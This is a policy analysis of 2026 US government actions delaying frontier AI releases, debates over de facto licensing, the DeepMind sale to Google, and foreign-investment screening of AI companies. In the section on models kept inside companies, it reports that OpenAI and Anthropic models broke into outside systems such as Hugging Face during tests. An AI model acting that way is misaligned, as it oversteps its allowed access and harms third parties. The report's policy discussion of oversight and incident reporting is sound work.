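OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Instead, it announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners, which it said the government had requested. Altman called it "bad news" and promised a general release as quickly as possible. OpenAI shared the list of partners with the government. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials had to approve each partner individually.

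On 8 July the administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the preview. OpenAI's public statements mention a request but no legal order. The company called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. The episode makes it less likely that the government had acted against Anthropic purely out of spite, since the government also delayed a competitor. But OpenAI could keep serving its chosen customers, while Anthropic had to switch off a model that people already depended on.

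Google appears to have had an easier time. On 21 July it said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### Licensing in all but name?

A licence is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The United States does not license AI models in this sense, because a company can legally release one without consulting anybody. Critics reply that the threat of a letter like Anthropic's has much the same effect as requiring a licence.

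Critics on both the American right and left say the government is in effect licensing models. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that a supposedly voluntary scheme had become compulsory approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, quoted by Fortune (2026), called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case, citing the sequence of events: Trump disclaimed any licensing power on 2 June, the Commerce Department forced two models offline on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a delay it plainly did not want.

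Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before sending the letter. Anthropic declined, and the government then compelled it. OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew this when officials asked them for something similar. The reported requests to pause cryptography research in the autumn, which the NSA disputes, would fit the same pattern.

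There is still little evidence for calling it a system. Both clear cases happened in the same month, before the framework existed, and each delay lasted less than three weeks. Small companies and open-weight developers have faced nothing comparable. The critics have shown that the government can stop a release by a large American company, but not that every such company now needs permission.

The government can defend its methods as necessary for speed and secrecy. A statute can take years and an ordinary regulation months, and by then a model with new hacking abilities would be widely available. An is-informed letter takes effect the day it is issued and can be lifted just as quickly. If officials had explained the jailbreak publicly on 12 June, they might have taught it to attackers before Anthropic could fix it.

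These are good reasons to act first and explain later in an emergency, but they don't justify leaving the rules unwritten afterwards. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A real licensing law would probably burden companies more often than the present arrangement does, but it would also give them published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a court to appeal to.

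Unwritten rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly approving one political party, but not the other, as a "trusted partner" before an election. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to one president being able to decide such things alone, without telling anyone why.

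### Models that stay inside the company

A review tied to release does not help with models that a company never releases. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask whether a model still under development would be covered, but the 30 days count back from the planned release to partners. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any review began.

Such models can do harm without being released. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models. Gao describes these as AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests. The framework that officials showed to companies in August had no process for reporting such incidents to the public, and Congress has passed no law defining them or assigning anyone to investigate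 them. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that voluntary reports have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and a clearer view of how companies use models internally. The discoveries in cryptography support the call for a clearer view of internal use, since they came from unreleased models and two companies reported them by choice.

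The safety commitment that six companies signed with the White House in September comes closer to addressing the problem because it covers what happens inside the company. Duball reported that the signatories promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also covers oversight by company boards. But this commitment is also voluntary. Export law reached further into a company's internal work in June, when the letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models. American employees could still work with them, so the restriction would offer little protection if the danger came from the model itself.

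### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate much of this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*.

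The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot itself order a company to submit or withdraw a model, but its members can use the powers of their own agencies. Clayton promised a report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

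Clayton, who is in charge of the government's AI task force, opposes a general slowdown. In September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that new models need more time for proper evaluation, and Altman and Elon Musk, who head competing companies, supported him. Clayton rejected the idea and said that "the risk of not being first is high". A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, which may be why the three wanted the pace to change for everyone.

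Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a law. The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the export question, but the Senate had not passed it by the end of June. Members of the House have also introduced a bipartisan FRONTIER Act. The Center for American Progress regards that bill and a separate AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models. The think tank proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a standard process for evaluating models and for remedies proportionate to the problem. In June, for example, officials might have asked Anthropic to restrict Fable's cybersecurity functions for a few days and left the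 rest running.

The companies want different laws. OpenAI favours a single national standard that would override the states' AI laws. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, and would keep the state laws unless Congress passes something as strong. Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits. After the government shut down its models, Anthropic repeated in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

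## What did Britain gain and lose when DeepMind was sold to Google?

The US government was able to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company. Britain has no similar power over Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, although researchers in London did much of the work behind it. They work for DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in January 2014. People still disagree about whether Britain gave up a company that could have rivalled OpenAI, or got twelve years of excellent research paid for by Google.

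### The 2014 sale

Google never announced the price. British accounts usually give £400 million, about $660 million at the time. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* puts it at $650 million. Hodson gives $600 million in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine based on 25 mostly anonymous sources.

Hassabis had a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta), which he has discussed in an interview with Fortune. According to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, he talked to Mark Zuckerberg and concluded that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. Google's co-founder Larry Page was a more natural buyer because he had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

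DeepMind was not short of cash, according to Hodson, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. But he wanted far more money and computing power than games were likely to provide, and he wanted to keep choosing the research himself. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's resources and let it remain a separate entity based in London.

DeepMind was based in Britain, but much of its early funding came from abroad. Peter Thiel, an American investor, put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, and other early backers came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong. Much of the purchase price therefore went abroad.

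The British government made no formal statement about the sale. The AI Now Institute found only one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research funding months after the deal. Ministers would have struggled to intervene anyway. With narrow exceptions, the merger law of the time let them review a takeover only if the target had a British turnover above £70 million, or if the two companies together would supply at least a quarter of some market. Both tests depended on current sales, so they missed DeepMind, which sold almost nothing and whose value lay in what its staff might invent.

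### What happened to Google's promises

Google agreed to all three of the founders' requests, according to *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google would set up an independent ethics board, keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work, and give the laboratory considerable autonomy.

According to Hodson, the contract behind the first promise was the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. One source said that all three founders sat on the board. The board's control covered only a technology that did not yet exist, and somebody would have had to decide when it had arrived. Until then, Google could use everything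 DeepMind made.

The Chinese article reports that the ethics board met once, never published its membership and was replaced by Google's general AI principles. Google issued those principles in 2018, but a year later Hodson's source still described the agreement as legally solid. The article and the source may have been referring to different bodies. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions, and outsiders still can't tell whether the agreement is in force.

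A separate promise about medical records failed sooner. In 2016 DeepMind began building Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. DeepMind said it would never connect the patients' data to Google's products, and Suleyman appointed a panel of outsiders to review the work. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and moved the Streams team into it, and the panel closed. The hospitals still controlled the data under their contracts, so the move did not by itself give Google the records. But Streams was no longer run by the British company that patients had trusted, or reviewed by its outside panel.

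DeepMind's leaders also spent several years trying to win back their independence. According to 新智元, they had a $5 billion exit plan, and the American investor Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion towards it. DeepMind, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and independent outsiders would each have held three of the nine board seats. The founders negotiated first with Page and then with Sundar Pichai, who refused because AI had become too important to Google's search and cloud businesses. The talks ended in 2021. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California.

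After the Project Maven protests, Google made a company-wide pledge on weapons and surveillance, and the ban on military work became part of it. That looked like a victory for DeepMind's founders, but it also meant that Google could change the rule for the whole company at once, as it did in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

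His signature makes it hard to treat this simply as Google breaking its word to him. He may have changed his mind, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine, or he may have accepted what he could no longer prevent. Many of his staff objected. In 2024 some had signed a letter asking Google to end military access to DeepMind's technology, and three months later they had received no real answer. More recently, DeepMind workers voted to unionise to try to keep the technology from the US military, according to *The UK cannot allow unions to ruin its AI revolution*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes them. Britain may not have lost anything when the pledge ended, since its own armed forces might want DeepMind's help, but it had no say in either decision.

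### What moved to California in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. He reports to Pichai, and nobody now holds the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

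Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The shift to California had begun more than a year earlier. In June 2025, Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would leave London for California and become Google's chief AI architect. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI for coding, also moved from Britain. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that running one laboratory from two continents had made decisions harder and frustrated researchers in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was also running months late, and several of the company's best-known researchers had left.

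Hassabis stayed in London. In April, Ahmed (2026) had described him in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* as very happy to remain there. In their messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis say that Hassabis will advise Kavukcuoglu from DeepMind's new London office and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind had also agreed with the British government to open an automated research laboratory in the country in 2026.

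Accounts differ on whether he wanted the change. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, sets out Google's version, in which he had been handing over Gemini for a year and preferred science to management. She also describes a less friendly version, in which he demanded more control after a row over image generation in 2024 and got it. The reason matters less to Britain than the fact that the person who decides what Gemini's developers do next is in California.

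Google calls London an important hub, and the evidence so far of a shift to the San Francisco area concerns a few leaders, not the hundreds of researchers who work under them. An anonymous source quoted by 新智元 therefore goes too far in claiming that all of Google's real AI research now takes place around San Francisco. Other jobs tend to follow senior ones, though, so the research may move there over several years.

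### One per cent of Alphabet

*London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column carried by ThePrint, tries to estimate what Britain missed. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and has since gained about $4 trillion. If DeepMind accounts for only 1 per cent of Alphabet's current value, it would be worth $44 billion (about £33 billion). That is about 80 times what Google paid, and would place DeepMind among the 25 largest companies in the FTSE 100, the index of leading shares in London.

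The column uses 1 per cent as an illustration and states that nobody knows the true share. Even if the figure is right, comparing DeepMind's 2014 price with its 2026 value overstates the case for keeping it, because Alphabet's own value rose elevenfold over those years. If the sellers had put their whole $660 million into Google shares, they would now have about $7.3 billion. At 1 per cent, DeepMind would be worth six times that amount.

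An independent DeepMind would also have needed outside funding. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, and most of its modest income came from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet later wrote off about $1.5 billion that DeepMind owed it. Investors would have wanted shares in return for sums like these. If they had ended up with half the company, the original owners would have $22 billion of the $44 billion.

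DeepMind might also have failed. If we assume for simplicity that failure would have left the owners with nothing, they would have needed at least a one-in-three chance of reaching $44 billion to do better than by selling the company and buying Google shares. Few start-ups without revenue have odds that good. But the odds needed depend heavily on what counts as success. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in 2025, and if DeepMind could have matched that on the same terms, a 3 per cent chance would have been enough.

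OpenAI is an awkward comparison, however, because the sale helped to create it. Hassabis has said that Google's purchase of DeepMind prompted Musk and Sam Altman to join forces, and they founded OpenAI the following year. An independent DeepMind might have faced less competition, but it might also have found it much harder to raise money, since the contest between Google and OpenAI later persuaded investors to spend so heavily on AI.

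The sum also leaves out people who learned their trade at DeepMind and then started companies. David Silver, one of its most distinguished researchers, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised $1.1 billion in his first round, well above what Google had paid for DeepMind. Simon Bouton, who oversees DeepMind's operational staff, reportedly plans to join another London start-up, CuspAI. Not all of this is due to the sale, because an independent DeepMind would have trained people too, though probably fewer of them. Some of the talent has gone to California, where Suleyman started his next company and Oriol Vinyals, a leading DeepMind researcher, joined a new company in August.

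Most of these figures describe what shareholders would have gained, and many of DeepMind's shareholders were foreign. Britain itself clearly gained a large number of highly skilled jobs and most of its standing in the field. The AI Now Institute cites a calculation that Britain had 7.2 per cent of the citations among the top 100 recent AI papers in 2023, but only 1.9 per cent without DeepMind, so one foreign-owned laboratory accounted for almost three quarters of Britain's share.

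### Hogarth's question and Clegg's answer

In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government body that became the AI Security Institute, asked whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it should still buy DeepMind back. Hogarth thought highly of Google and accepted that selling was probably the founders' best option. To carry out a similar plan alone, they would have had to raise nearly $500 million between 2014 and 2018, when investors rarely gave such sums to companies without revenue. But even if the sale was best for the founders, he found it hard to believe that it had not left Britain worse off.

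Buying DeepMind back was never very realistic. Hogarth wondered whether Google would want $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and thought it would probably refuse almost any price from a competitor. The government's whole AI programme at the time was worth about £600 million over several years. Hogarth also found little support for the idea in Parliament. Conservative MPs brought up British Leyland, the carmaker the state rescued at great expense in the 1970s, while Labour's leaders were more interested in nationalising railways. A purchase would be even harder now, because DeepMind's staff and software have been mixed with Google Brain's since 2023.

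Blocking the sale in 2014 would not have given DeepMind any computing power. The founders could still have licensed their work to Google or taken jobs there, and their researchers had offers from Facebook. A veto would have worked only if someone in Britain had been willing to invest several hundred million dollars, and the state had no fund for that purpose.

Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister when Google bought DeepMind, and neither he nor Vince Cable, the business secretary, objected. When Dunn (2026) asked him in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* whether he regretted it, he replied, "No. My answer is no." He said that America had offered the founders the quickest route to capital and computing power, that British companies would inevitably look abroad for both, and that Britain should be proud of them. He also called it "fantastic" that DeepMind was still headquartered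 in London, which kept its intellectual capital there.

Clegg spent seven years as a senior executive at Facebook and is now a director of Nscale, which builds data centres, so he has reasons to be relaxed about foreign technology money. His point about capital is still a good one, and Hogarth largely agrees with it. His point about the headquarters is much weaker now, because Google moved control of the laboratory to California less than four months after he made it in April 2026. Dunn also noted that DeepMind's intellectual property, as distinct from the people who produce it, belongs to Alphabet.

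In the same interview Clegg complained that Britain and Europe depend on American technology to a degree incompatible with "basic sovereignty". He can hold both opinions only if he thinks nobody could have prevented this particular dependence. Given the evidence about funding, he is probably right that ministers could not have kept DeepMind independent with the tools they had. But they could have asked Google for commitments to protect British interests. The American drug company Pfizer offered Downing Street such commitments when it tried to buy AstraZeneca a few months after the DeepMind sale. Google seems to have made its promises only to DeepMind's founders.

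### Why the promises faded

Britain has lost parts of DeepMind roughly in the order in which they became inconvenient for Google. Its limited control of the shares ended on the day of the sale. DeepMind then remained a largely separate organisation for nine years, until it merged with Google Brain, and its chief executive ran it from London for twelve and a half years. The offices and most of the research staff are still in London.

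For years it suited Google to leave DeepMind alone. Hodson points out that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to the parent company, and that Google would much rather have them in London than at Facebook. DeepMind was also a small expense that brought excellent publicity. Once Google needed Gemini to defend its search business, a semi-independent laboratory eight time zones away became a serious commercial problem. By then, rivals were hiring its researchers anyway.

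The founders' bargaining power also peaked before they signed. Until then they could go to Facebook instead. Afterwards they could only threaten to resign, which would have lost them the part of their payment that depended on staying. Page, who had wanted DeepMind and sympathised with its aims, stopped running Alphabet in 2019. His successor, Pichai, inherited the promises, but he also had shareholders who expected him to beat OpenAI.

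Nobody outside the deal could hold Google to it. The founders and Google could change their agreement whenever both sides consented, and because they kept it secret, the public could not tell when they had. "A considerable degree of independence" is very hard to measure. A promise about jobs is easier to check, such as SoftBank's pledge to increase staff numbers in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. But according to the Bloomberg column, buyers usually put a time limit on such pledges or find a way to avoid keeping them. Britain had not obtained even a jobs pledge from Google, so ministers had no commitment to enforce when the top job left London in August 2026.

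## How can a government stop a foreign purchase of an AI company?

If Google tried to buy DeepMind today, British ministers could review the sale before it closed. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, applies regardless of the target's revenue, so a laboratory with skilled staff but no sales is no longer exempt. In this process, called investment screening, officials check a purchase for risks to national security and can attach conditions to it or block it. Screening works best against buyers the government distrusts. It is poorly suited to keeping headquarters and profits at home when the buyer comes from an ally, which in AI is usually the United States.

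### How Britain screens a purchase

A buyer, whether British or foreign, must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes in a company that does sensitive work in any of 17 areas of the economy. It must notify again before passing 50 per cent or reaching 75 per cent. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office examines the deal, and a minister decides. Since July 2026 that minister has been Louise Haigh, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

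If the parties close the deal before the government clears it, the deal is void, and Reed Smith (2026) warns that they have also committed a criminal offence. The maximum fine is £10 million or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The government has never fined anyone for failing to notify, though it found 42 possible cases in the year to March 2026.

AI is one of the 17 areas, but the compulsory rules cover only some AI work. The regulations define AI as technology that lets a device or software perceive its environment through data, interpret that data in a way meant to approximate thinking, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a set objective. A company that researches or develops this technology is covered only if the work is meant to identify or track objects, people or events, to build advanced robots, or to improve cybersecurity. A laboratory whose models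 design medicines might therefore not have to notify. A frontier company probably would, because it would be hard to argue that none of its work concerned cybersecurity.

The government has not updated this definition since 2022 but plans to. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) says the new definition will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most of those that only use them. The original proposal also added companies whose work improves the capabilities of AI. If that addition is kept, more model makers but fewer of their customers would have to notify. As of late September 2026, the changes still needed secondary legislation.

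Ministers can also call in a deal that did not require notification, including a smaller stake that gives the buyer real influence over the company, or a purchase of assets such as software and know-how. They must act within six months of learning of the deal and no later than five years after it closes. Some buyers notify voluntarily to remove that risk.

Once the parties file, officials check that the form is complete, which took 11 working days on average last year for compulsory notifications. The government then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. That assessment lasts another 30 working days, and ministers can add 45 more, or longer if the buyer agrees. The clock stops whenever officials formally demand information. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives a median of 122 working days, more than five months, between the arrival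 of a notification and a final order.

A final order can impose conditions, prohibit a deal or unwind one that has already closed. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, bought Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. Sixteen months later ministers ordered it to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory, and Nexperia sold to Vishay, an American company.

A buyer who objects can ask the High Court for judicial review, normally within 28 days. The judges consider whether the minister acted lawfully, and they defer heavily to ministers on national security. LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, challenged an order to sell a regional broadband firm and lost in November 2024.

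### How the United States does it

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which includes nine departments and offices. CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers, and most of them file voluntarily. Filing is required for some investors backed by foreign governments, and for many purchases of companies whose technology the buyer would need an export licence to receive. It is uncertain whether the second rule covers an AI company, because the June dispute over Claude Fable 5 did not settle how export law applies to AI models.

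A sensible buyer of a frontier AI company would file with CFIUS even when filing is voluntary. CFIUS's power to review a deal it hasn't cleared never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American video equipment maker it had bought in 2020. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it can't review it again unless the parties misled officials or broke a condition.

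The buyer can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more. If the committee can't find conditions that would remove the danger, it refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The process can take longer than these limits suggest, because parties who run out of time often withdraw their notice and file it again, and the deadlines pause when Congress fails to fund the government. Funding lapses froze active cases for more than 120 days in total, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025.

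The same report lists the conditions officials used that year. These restricted the transfer of intellectual property, required some facilities to stay in the United States, separated computer networks, put government-approved people on boards and made companies keep supplying the government. CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of the year and made 40 site visits, about one visit for every six sets. Where they don't visit, officials depend mainly on company reports, auditors and monitors.

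Only the president can prohibit a purchase, and Congress has barred the courts from reviewing that decision. A buyer can still challenge the procedure in court. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind farm company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply.

### What the figures show

| | Britain, April 2025 to March 2026 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
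| Filings | 1,324 notifications | 207 notices and 140 declarations |
| In-depth reviews | 60 | 114 |
| Allowed with conditions | 8 | 15 |
| Prohibited | 1 | 2 |
| AI's share of in-depth reviews | 7 per cent | Not published |

The two countries' figures count different things. Most British notifications involve a British buyer, while an American deal can be counted more than once because parties refiled 51 of the 61 notices they withdrew. But both governments prohibit very few deals. The table leaves out buyers who gave up before a decision. In Britain, parties withdrew from four deals that the government had called in for review, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, counts seven American deals that collapsed because CFIUS found no adequate conditions or the parties refused the ones it proposed.

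AI made up a much smaller share of the deals Britain reviewed in depth last year. According to Addleshaw Goddard, AI accounted for 21 per cent of in-depth reviews and 18 per cent of final orders in 2024–25. In 2025–26 it accounted for 7 per cent of reviews, or about four deals, and Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) lists no AI deal among the final orders. With numbers this small, two or three unusual purchases could explain the change. Data infrastructure's share of reviews rose from 11 to 30 per cent, so officials may also be more worried about who owns data centres than who owns software.

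CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI. A frontier AI company could appear under software publishing, scientific research or computer systems design, so outsiders can't tell how many AI purchases the committee examined.

### The European Union's revised law

In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block a purchase. If Samsung wanted to buy all of Mistral, France would screen the deal under French law. A 2019 EU regulation lets the European Commission and other member states comment, but it doesn't require countries to have a screening law.

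The EU's Council and Parliament agreed on a replacement for the 2019 regulation in December 2025. It requires every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive areas, including AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. It also covers purchases made through a European subsidiary that a foreign company controls, which the old regulation mostly missed. The new duties start 18 months after the new regulation enters into force, so they can't apply before the middle of 2027. France will still make the final decision on any purchase of Mistral, and a country that wants the investment can still accept a purchase that other member states object to.

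### Moran's three threats

Almost any foreign purchase can be made to sound dangerous. In *Three Threats* (2009) the economist Theodore Moran offered a way to separate real dangers from protectionism. A foreign owner could

- refuse, delay or attach conditions to supplies that the country needs,
- carry away technology that the owner or its government could use to do harm, or
- gain a means of spying or sabotage.

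Moran would not block a purchase merely because one of these threats is possible. A refusal to supply is a serious threat only if there are few other suppliers and changing to one of them is expensive. Technology is worth protecting only if the buyer can't easily get it elsewhere. When the Chinese company Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business in 2005, many firms made similar machines, so Lenovo could not cut off America's supply of computers or learn much that was secret.

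British practice looks fairly similar. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds three recurring concerns in past decisions: disruption of critical infrastructure or dependence on others for it, damage to Britain's defence and intelligence capabilities, and transfers that would help an adversary. It adds that officials often go beyond traditional national security, for instance to secure British access to an important capability.

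### A £2 billion offer

Suppose an American cloud company offers £2 billion for Larkfield, a fictional London laboratory with 200 staff. Hospitals use Larkfield's model to summarise patient records, and a defence contractor uses it to find vehicles in satellite images. The satellite work makes notification compulsory. The lawyers file the form, and officials accept it on working day 11.

The minister has until day 41 to clear the deal, but instead calls it in because of the defence contractor. Officials now have until day 71, or day 116 if they use the extension. Larkfield is losing money and its best researchers have offers from other companies, so the founders want an answer well before then.

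Officials first check whether the hospitals have other suppliers. Several companies sell models that could summarise patient records, so by Moran's test the new owner has little leverage over the hospitals. But most of those companies are American, and Washington could cut off foreign users again, as it did in June, so five suppliers under one government give less protection than Moran's count suggests. The minister could require Larkfield to leave a working copy of its model in Britain and to keep supporting its British customers. Ministers imposed a similar condition in 2025, when they made the American buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, which makes scientific instruments, continue to manufacture in Britain and supply from there.

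Officials worry less about the technology, because the buyer already has better general models than Larkfield and Britain shares far more sensitive military secrets with the United States. Officials might still want some control over whether the buyer could later sell the satellite software.

The risk of spying is harder to dismiss, because an American warrant could force the new owner to hand over patient records under its control. Officials could insist that the hospitals keep the records on their own machines, and that only people with British security clearance work on the defence contract. On day 95 the minister approves the purchase with these conditions, and the American company pays.

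Two years later the buyer moves Larkfield's chief executive and its next big project to California. It assigns the patents to an American subsidiary, which then collects most of the profit. None of this breaks a condition, and the hospitals still have their model. If Larkfield is by then worth £10 billion, the £8 billion gain belongs to the buyer's shareholders.

Moran might say that screening had worked. He meant his test to stop politicians from using national security as an excuse to protect local firms, and where profits go is a question for tax and industrial policy. The test should stay narrow because a minister who can block any sale can also do favours for a rival bidder. But governments apply it to one deal at a time, so Britain could allow the sale of ten laboratories like Larkfield, each sale harmless by itself, and end up with no company able to train a frontier model. A 2022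 American executive order partly addresses this problem by telling CFIUS to consider the pattern of foreign investment across an industry.

British law makes it difficult to add a condition about headquarters, since a final order must be necessary to address a security risk and proportionate to it. The United States has interpreted national security more broadly. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, although Japan is a close ally. President Trump allowed it that June under a security agreement whose terms included keeping U.S. Steel's headquarters in Pittsburgh.

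### Arm

Arm, a Cambridge company, designs the processors in nearly all smartphones and licenses the designs to chip makers. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought it in 2016 for £24 billion. The offer came less than a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and Philip Hammond, the chancellor, welcomed it as a sign that the country was still open to investors.

SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British staff within five years. Unlike Google's promises over DeepMind, these were public, and they were binding under the Takeover Code, which governs bids for listed companies. They expired in September 2021, and six months later Arm announced that it would cut up to 15 per cent of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States.

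In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion. British ministers ordered investigations on both competition and national security grounds, and America's Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal in December 2021. The companies abandoned the deal two months later. Moran's first threat helps to explain why Nvidia met so much more resistance than SoftBank had when it bought Arm. Nvidia competed with many of Arm's customers, who had few alternatives, and could have gained by treating them badly, whereas SoftBank made no chips and earned more by licensing Arm's designs to everyone.

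SoftBank then listed Arm in New York in September 2023, although British prime ministers had lobbied for London. The listing valued Arm at about $54.5 billion, which in dollar terms was about 70 per cent more than SoftBank had paid. SoftBank kept about 90 per cent of the shares, so there was no change of control for the government to block under screening law.

In June 2026 Peter Kyle, business secretary since the previous autumn, said that he would have blocked the 2016 sale. Hammond and his colleagues would have struggled to do so, because they could intervene only on a few public-interest grounds and would have had to argue that a Japanese investor with no chip business endangered national security. A minister could make a better case under the 2021 Act, because so many products depend on Arm's designs. Even then, conditions on supply would address most of the security concern, and a court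 might ask why the minister had blocked the sale instead. Britain mainly lost the London listing and the rise in Arm's value, and the Act does not protect either.

### What screening misses

A buyer can get much of what it wants from an AI company without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his company Inflection AI. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection's shareholders got their money back and still owned the company, but it had lost most of the people who made it valuable. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and Windsurf in 2025, each for more than $2 billion.

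The American company in the invented case could copy this by licensing Larkfield's model and offering jobs to its 60 best researchers. It would not have to notify the government, because it would not be buying shares. Competition officials have begun to examine such deals. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but found no harm to competition and cleared it.

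Security officials could call in the licence. Britain first prohibited a deal under the Act in July 2022, when it blocked the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The only prohibition of 2025–26 also concerned assets, which a joint venture with a Chinese partner wanted to acquire from Versarien, a British maker of advanced materials. But the Act does not stop people from resigning, so if the minister blocked the licence, the 60 researchers could still leave and build a similar model from memory. Their employment contracts might delay them for a few months.

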